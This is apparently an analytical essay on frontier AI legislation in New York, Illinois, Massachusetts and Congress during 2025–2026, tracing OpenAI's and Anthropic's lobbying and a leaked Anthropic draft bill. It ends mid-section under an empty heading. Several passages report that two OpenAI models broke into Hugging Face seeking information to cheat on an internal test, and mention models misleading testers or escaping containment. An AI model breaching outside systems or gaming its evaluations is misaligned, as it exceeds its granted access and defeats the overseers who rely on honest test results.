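New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing unsafe models and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The final version that Governor Kathy Hochul approved has no such ban and closely follows SB 53.

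### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and can sign it in return for changes that legislators agree to pass in their next session. The San Francisco Public Press reported that technology lobbyists exploited this unusual procedure. They had six months after the votes to lobby Governor Hochul.

On 17 June Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, asked the governor to reject the bill on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, arguing that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and misplace liability on developers. Another trade group, American Innovators Network, cited voluntary precautions, writing in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that many developers "already follow internal safety protocols" and that the RAISE Act "duplicates existing safeguards". This is close to the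 simplest form of the argument that critics of scaling policies had predicted in 2023. Because it came from a trade group, it doesn't show what any of the five leading developers thought.

The claim of duplication was partly right, since all five developers had promised in Seoul to hold back a model they judged too dangerous. However, they did not face a $30 million fine for breaking their internal protocols.

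The American Innovators Network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the bill and about the same amount on Facebook, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like this one. Universities joined technology companies in an ad campaign that reached more than two million people, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

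In December Hochul sent legislators a counterproposal. It replaced the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She and the legislators then bargained for ten days.

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of unsafe models | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
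| Test for which companies have the main duties | Spending on computing power | Yearly revenue | Yearly revenue of at least $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, won back other provisions besides the deadline. Developers must describe their precautions in "detail" and explain how they handle each risk, while California requires them to explain only how they "approach" it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). This makes it a little harder for developers to write a framework so vague that they can't violate it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, a power that no California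 agency has under SB 53. Large developers must register with the office and pay its running costs. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection, like Newsom's in 2024, did not concern the companies' voluntary commitments.

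Some of Hochul's critics suspected other reasons. The investor Ron Conway, who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, and Tech:NYC, an industry association, had both recently held fundraisers for her, according to The American Prospect. The evidence that OpenAI influenced her is better. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, claimed particular success in shaping both the California and New York laws through their governors, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had fought OpenAI over SB 53, also said that OpenAI had pressed Hochul to copy California.

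After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and asked for a federal law, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

### The liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI next backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they published safety documents, and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes statements from both companies confirming their positions.

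The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for some "critical harms". The bill used this term for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on its tests, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

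People injured by a company's carelessness can normally sue it for negligence. Suppose a developer's protocol promises to test whether its model can help with biological weapons. The company runs the test, but designs it so badly that it misses the danger, and a terrorist later uses the model to kill 500 people. Under SB 3444, the families would have had to prove that the company was reckless. The developer would have had less protection if the attack had killed or injured only 60 people and done little damage to property, because the bill's liability shield would not have applied and the families could have sued for negligence.

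A developer with a similar protocol would also have counted as meeting the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU code of practice, or if it let a federal agency test its models under an agreement. Lehane had proposed the same two options to Newsom in August 2025, but his proposal would have excused OpenAI only from California's safety requirements. Illinois would also have accepted compliance with another state's similar law. OpenAI already had to publish a framework under SB 53, so it could have gained immunity in Illinois without doing more than California required.

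OpenAI told Wired that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind.

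In the SB 1047 debate, Anthropic had wanted courts to examine a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe and make the developer pay if the plan was poor. SB 3444 would have used the same kind of document to block most such cases. Developers could have gained legal protection from a document they wrote themselves, which is arguably worth more to them than using voluntary commitments to argue against having a law.

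Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill's findings on why voluntary frameworks are not enough closely follow California's.

SB 3444 never got out of committee. The last recorded action was on 22 May, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

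### Illinois's audit law

By then OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, a stricter Illinois bill that Anthropic also backed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly third-party audit of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Before signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported.

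The rest of SB 315 uses the same template as the California and New York laws. It adds stronger internal channels for employees to report problems and stops cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

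The auditors will mainly check whether a company has made the disclosures the law requires and followed its own framework. An auditor should notice if OpenAI skips a test it promised to run, but the company could still pass the audit if the test was too easy. This limits how much the audits can improve safety, but they address one of the oldest complaints about voluntary frameworks, that companies check their own work.

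In its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, OpenAI accepted independent audits at times of its own choosing. It then opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. In Illinois, it endorsed a law that requires audits and does not let OpenAI choose when they happen. Calvin told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California law "without audits", and thought the endorsement looked like a "deliberate reset".

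### Reverse federalism and its rival

Lehane calls OpenAI's new strategy "reverse federalism". He wants several large states to pass nearly identical laws, which would amount to a national standard that Congress could later adopt, instead of the usual order in which Congress sets a national rule and the states work within it. He told Politico that the model was data privacy. Technology lobbyists had secured near-identical privacy laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing.

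He said OpenAI had stopped waiting for Congress because California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate, and the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. OpenAI then hired more state lobbyists, including people from Amazon and Meta, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reported that others in the industry also moved from blocking state laws to asking for consistent ones.

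Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (15 July 2026) lists what the common law should contain: published frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that going beyond these essentials risked "policy creep", and wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

OpenAI now accepted that states could bind it. This was a large concession compared with March 2025, when it had asked the federal government to exempt companies that voluntarily partnered with the government from state rules on frontier models. But if every state copies the same text, that text in effect limits how strict state rules can be. Congress could make that limit official by adopting the text as a federal ceiling.

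The legal website Terms.Law (2026) explains that Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last. Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures for the most powerful AI systems". But Anthropic thinks that only the federal government should be able to block the release of an unsafe model, a view that Fernandez said was still developing.

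The two strategies conflicted in Massachusetts, where the state Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI on 24 July. The section includes a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois, but it would also require developers to let independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would not have to follow the developer's guidelines. Their findings would be public, but Massachusetts could not use them to stop a company from developing a model.

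Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the country's "clearest and strongest" AI legislation (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI and Google opposed its AI provisions (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He also argued that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

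The delay is a fair concern, since every month without a good defensive model does some harm. But Fowler's comparison also shows what the Illinois audit leaves out, because an inspector who checks the brake lights learns little about whether the engine is about to explode.

Critics say Anthropic supports such laws to handicap its competitors. The bills it supports apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they would cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI and Google. WIRED points out that Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, two start-ups that have raised billions of dollars, may soon reach that threshold. Their revenue is still far below it.

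In early December the Massachusetts bill was still stuck in negotiations between the two chambers. The House had passed its version without frontier AI provisions, and the bill will die if the chambers do not agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### From the break-in to "more than voluntary commitments"

The break-in at Hugging Face came a few days after Lehane's July post. Two OpenAI models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, although SB 53 did not require it to, because nobody was hurt.

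On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to protect their systems better throughout development. The proposed monitoring fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it leaves out many other things that could go wrong inside a laboratory, such as a model misleading the people who test it. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, when there was little time to pass anything.

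OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also complained, as critics of scaling policies had for three years, that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

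Lehane also cited the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its letters against SB 1047 and on SB 53. He wrote that the framework required the company to slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, and he called for governments to set shared standards for when that should happen. He said OpenAI would also work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, but that these would "complement—not replace" federal law.

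The post endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets criteria for approving organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. SB 1119 would require age checks, audits and other protections for young people who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four bills. The legislature had already passed them, and Newsom signed the two on assessors and auditors the same day. As Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes those two, neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. They mainly affect the auditors, who must register by 2029. Still, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both as another source of conflicting rules, so OpenAI disagreed with part of its industry. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously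 declined to endorse some of the four and had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities.

### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

In the same post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. This is accurate for SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed before the legislature's session ended.

OpenAI's claim of support is misleading for SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom for what amounted to an exemption, and it praised the law only after he had signed it. Calvin called the claim "a little funny". OpenAI does now support the law and has helped to spread it, but a reader who did not know the history would assume from the claim that the company had helped SB 53 pass.

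OpenAI supported the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul approved, after lobbying her to weaken the one the legislature had passed. In Massachusetts, Lehane's wording covers the yearly audits but not the more frequent evaluations that Fowler had attacked three weeks earlier.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

The break-in is the obvious explanation for the August request, which closely follows the details of the incident. But it cannot explain the whole change, because OpenAI endorsed SB 315 two months earlier. Lehane's own explanation fits the spring shift better: Congress had refused to block state laws, large states were going to pass them anyway, and OpenAI preferred to influence the text.

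Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, suggested that OpenAI might also benefit from a regulatory "moat". He argued that new monitoring duties would cost smaller developers more than they cost OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI had warned Newsom of the same problem in 2025. Kimura's argument is weak while SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, and Lehane wanted federal rules to exempt start-ups too.

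OpenAI has a stronger competitive motive when it comes to its peers. It said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that already takes such measures gains if the law requires its rivals to take them too. A Google DeepMind employee made a similar point to Business Insider, doubting that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. The motive is selfish, but the disadvantage to companies that take precautions alone is also one of the best arguments for regulation.

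OpenAI's planned share offering could be another reason, because investors may worry about a company whose models break into other companies. There is little evidence for this. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports only that the request might help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it was promoting safe development.

OpenAI may also have changed its mind. It paused some of its own training over the summer and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Those steps are expensive and hard to dismiss as public relations. But Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

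The Massachusetts bill is the best test of how far OpenAI's position changed, because it was the one strict proposal the company could still influence. Fowler's warning against frequent outside evaluations appeared on 20 August, a month after the break-in and one day before OpenAI asked California for tougher rules. OpenAI had come to accept laws that made it keep its own promises, and had asked for new duties to monitor its models. But it still resisted letting a state send outsiders every few months to judge how dangerous those models were.

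## The federal bills of 2026 and Anthropic's leaked draft

Soon after the Illinois legislature passed its audit law, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a national one. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Members publish such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

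Much of the 269-page text deals with jobs, education, research and international cooperation. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, lists the provisions for frontier developers: reporting duties, mandatory third-party audits, whistleblower protection and possible civil penalties. The audits would have gone much further than those in Illinois, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the safety requirements would not apply to most companies that only use AI.

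The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, the draft would have put federal safety duties on developers in exchange.

Three years is still a long time to block these state laws. If Congress had passed the draft at the start of 2027, the block would have lasted until 2030. Federal law would have displaced New York's law and the Illinois audits before anyone learned how well they worked, and developers would have faced federal audits instead.

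Reactions depended largely on how people weighed the draft's federal safety framework against its preemption of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong that went through the draft section by section, was more favourable. House Democrats' own commission on AI thought the draft was too small a response to the problem, and Trahan had already faced significant criticism over preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

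### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a federal proposal within a week of the draft, OpenAI's eight days before Anthropic's. OpenAI's proposal included obligations for developers, which the company's March 2025 submission to the White House had lacked. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had spelled out preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Most of what the system needed to work did not exist yet, and OpenAI was leaving much of it for policymakers to build.

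Congress can override a state law with one sentence, but a federal agency may need years to develop reliable tests. A bill that overrides state rules and orders federal tests at the same time could therefore end the state rules long before the tests are ready.

Anthropic took the opposite position on 10 June, urging Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set the minimum at a law "at least as strong as" the company's new proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. It also called for the government to have more power to block dangerous models than "existing proposals in Congress" would give it. The Great American AI Act was six days old, so Anthropic was in effect calling it too weak on this point.

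In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the proposal, Amodei explained why the company now wanted more than transparency. He repeated his 2024 argument that detailed rules written too early might miss the real risks, and said Anthropic had backed disclosure laws for that reason. But he thought Claude Mythos Preview had since proved the danger. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they are unsafe. He wrote that models should undergo compulsory testing and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release.

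The rules in Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The spending test would also cover a heavily funded start-up with almost no revenue, which the $500 million revenue test in the state laws excludes.

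Under this plan, developers would publish a safety framework and follow it, as they already must in California. Every six months they would also publish a report on the risks from their models, including risky models they use only internally. Anthropic wanted them to report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days even if nobody had been hurt, which SB 53 does not require. It also wanted to protect contractors who raise concerns, as well as employees. This was a change from 2024, when Anthropic asked California to narrow SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers.

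Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough," a point critics of scaling policies had been making since 2023. Each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions.

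Anthropic worried that companies would shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, rate their rigour, and perhaps assign the best ones to companies at random in high-stakes cases. Public or pooled funding could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judged.

Anthropic offered options for blocking a model. A federal agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for these remedies, with a faster procedure in emergencies. Congress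 could also forbid the agency from acting on its own estimate of the risk.

Anthropic proposed that even a strong federal law should preempt state law only on subjects that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Complying with the federal law should not give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. On liability, OpenAI had requested the opposite from California in 2025 and supported it in Illinois's SB 3444.

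Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl News report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing legislation on the risks of advanced AI. Thune leads the Senate's Republicans and Klobuchar is a Democrat, so their agreement would have mattered to both parties. Punchbowl's unnamed sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put the legislation on hold.

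An anonymous account of a stalled negotiation is thin evidence that Anthropic obstructed a law. The company could have objected that the bill overrode state rules without being strong enough to replace them, which was its public position, or that the bill demanded too much of developers. Only the first objection would be consistent with its June proposal, and the account doesn't establish which one Anthropic made.

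### The draft that Politico published

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI part of their plan as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have required third-party evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and set standards and licensing requirements for the evaluators. It would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not state laws on subjects such as child safety.

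On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of another federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the EU's AI Act had also become public only because journalists obtained it. Both leaks let outsiders compare each company's public statements with the legal text it was asking for in private.

Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft required independent evaluators to check developers' models. But Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. They only had to register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators who found an imminent risk had 72 hours to report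 it to the department.

Bullock warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose one evaluator charges $2 million for two months of testing and another charges $300,000 for a week. If both have certified themselves, either one satisfies the law. A developer that chooses the second saves $1.7 million and will probably receive fewer unfavorable findings. Anthropic had described this danger in June and proposed several remedies, but the draft included none of them.

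The draft also made it difficult to stop a dangerous model. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and Hashim reports that it would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings.

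Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, since the department's whole case would rest on it, but only the developer's lawyers could cite a statutory requirement that the court consider the harm they were arguing.

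Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon capable of killing thousands, but cannot predict when anyone will try. Under the option Anthropic described in June, the agency could act on that finding of significant risk alone. Under the October draft, the department would have to prove the danger again from the beginning and convince a judge that it was imminent.

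| Subject | Anthropic's public framework, June | Anthropic's leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be an evaluator | Bodies that meet published standards, perhaps with a licence | Bodies that certify themselves |
| Evaluators' funding | Public or pooled money encouraged | Developer may pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, a poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
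| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A court, without deference to the department or evaluators |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered, with possible wider rule-making | Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State frontier laws | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Give way on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

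Going to court was one of the options Anthropic had listed in June, so that part of the draft did not contradict the framework. But the draft contained the arrangement most protective of developers and added further obstacles. It also fell clearly short of the framework on evaluators and on updating the rules. Under the condition Anthropic had set in June, Congress should not have overridden state laws in exchange for this bill.

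### Was it weaker than the FRONTIER Act?

Hashim, who writes for Transformer, thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker. The two bills treated most state laws similarly, but the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc said that no other federal agency or official could have suspended one either. Calvin concluded that an order restricting a frontier model would probably be harder to obtain under the draft than under existing law.

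The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what made a model safe enough, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI companies, said that if Congress overrode state safety laws, it should at least create a regime "that can evolve in time". Anthropic had asked for this flexibility when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Hashim found the omission indefensible given the company's own forecasts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that AI systems might be fully capable of improving themselves by the following year.

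Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim praised its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Those are serious risks, and the summer's break-ins had shown that containment was a problem. But good security plans are not enough under a law that gives the government very little power to act when they fail.

Both Hashim and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. Mowshowitz thought the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. Hashim linked this fear to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic and described the executive branch as "capricious". The government could use a power to halt models to punish a company that had annoyed the president. In his June essay, Amodei had asked for safeguards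 against political favouritism, so Anthropic did not invent the concern to justify the draft.

Anthropic's own framework suggested an alternative. Congress could let the agency impose a temporary order in an emergency, and the order would end unless a court upheld it within a set period. That would limit abuse without leaving a dangerous model in use during the court case.

### Anthropic's first reply

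Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days in a statement, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see how the June framework might look as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few of them. He said the text did not include everything the company hoped would eventually become law.

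Cimino conceded most on preemption, calling the wording "not precise enough". He said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit other regulation, so a company that wanted a law had to take preemption seriously.

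This describes the politics fairly but doesn't explain the draft's weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act, which had a Republican sponsor, had already offered those members preemption together with stronger rules for evaluators, so Anthropic had no obvious need to ask for less in return.

Cimino also said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's position in June 2025, when he was open to replacing state laws with a federal standard that required only disclosure.

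Cimino compared the draft's approach to blocking models to existing powers over urgent workplace and chemical dangers, where a court can act quickly. He argued that halting a model was a substantial power and that courts should apply a meaningful standard before allowing it, but he agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody could ever meet it. He also said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place, which answers part of Calvin's complaint but not the part about state courts.

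Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because workplace hazards do ordinary amounts of damage, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He noted that even the workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He believed it could already do so in practice, as it had with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He thought a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be better for everyone, including Anthropic.

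Cimino defended the danger threshold by saying that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law. The numbers are the same as those in SB 53, but California uses them to define which risks a company must write about, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could intervene. A high threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because the company can still choose to act on smaller risks. In a law about blocking models, the government cannot act on anything below the threshold.

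Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so to block the models involved, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that they were about to do far more harm than they already had. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

### Amodei's account in December

In early December, Amodei addressed the draft in the same X post in which he defended Anthropic's part in SB 1047. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he confirmed congressional offices had asked for legislative language. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning a set of concepts into a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad. He had not read the text. He also described it as less than a formal bill and said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

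Amodei's account differs slightly from Cimino's. In October Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legal language, roughly what the offices had requested. In December Amodei described the complete document as a mistake. Both accounts can be partly true, since staff may have answered a reasonable request with a more finished text than their chief executive expected.

It is still surprising that he had not read the draft, because he had worked closely on SB 1047 and a federal law that overrode the states would have mattered far more than one Californian bill. If his account is accurate, he did not deliberately contradict his June essay, but Anthropic's published principles did not control what its lobbyists took to Congress. Members of Congress who received the draft had good reason to treat it as the company's real request.

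Amodei also said that Anthropic wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, so states could still go further. This goes beyond the June framework, which would have let a strong enough federal law completely displace state law on some subjects. He promised to personally join the company's state and federal lobbying over the coming months.

### Three proposals in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

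Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act therefore drops the part of the original trade that Bullock and other critics disliked most. But it sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on the new regulator and the states. Its position on preemption is now closer to what Amodei says Anthropic wants than Anthropic's own draft was.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. This is closer to the aviation comparison in Amodei's essay than Anthropic's leaked draft was. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, while under the draft a developer could have released a model unless the government persuaded a court to stop it. OpenAI moved in the same general direction in September when it called for mandatory national rules based on what models can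 do, though it did not go as far as accepting a licence for each release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of such an action. OpenAI would probably find this proposal the hardest to accept, because in 2026 it backed a liability shield in Illinois and opposed frequent outside evaluations in Massachusetts. Anthropic supported those evaluations and had asked for a form of liability in the SB 1047 debate.

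The same draft would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Amodei had called in a separate essay for pacing frontier development, but in October Cimino said those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (National Review, 1 December), Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside his company. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply to developers until the middle of 2028, and Clark thinks AI may be able to improve itself before then.

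## The White House accord and other voluntary agreements of late 2026

Congress had passed none of these federal bills by 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the same subject. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term that same day. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House lists Musk's company as SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

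The administration was under pressure to respond to the summer's break-ins, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

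### What the companies promised

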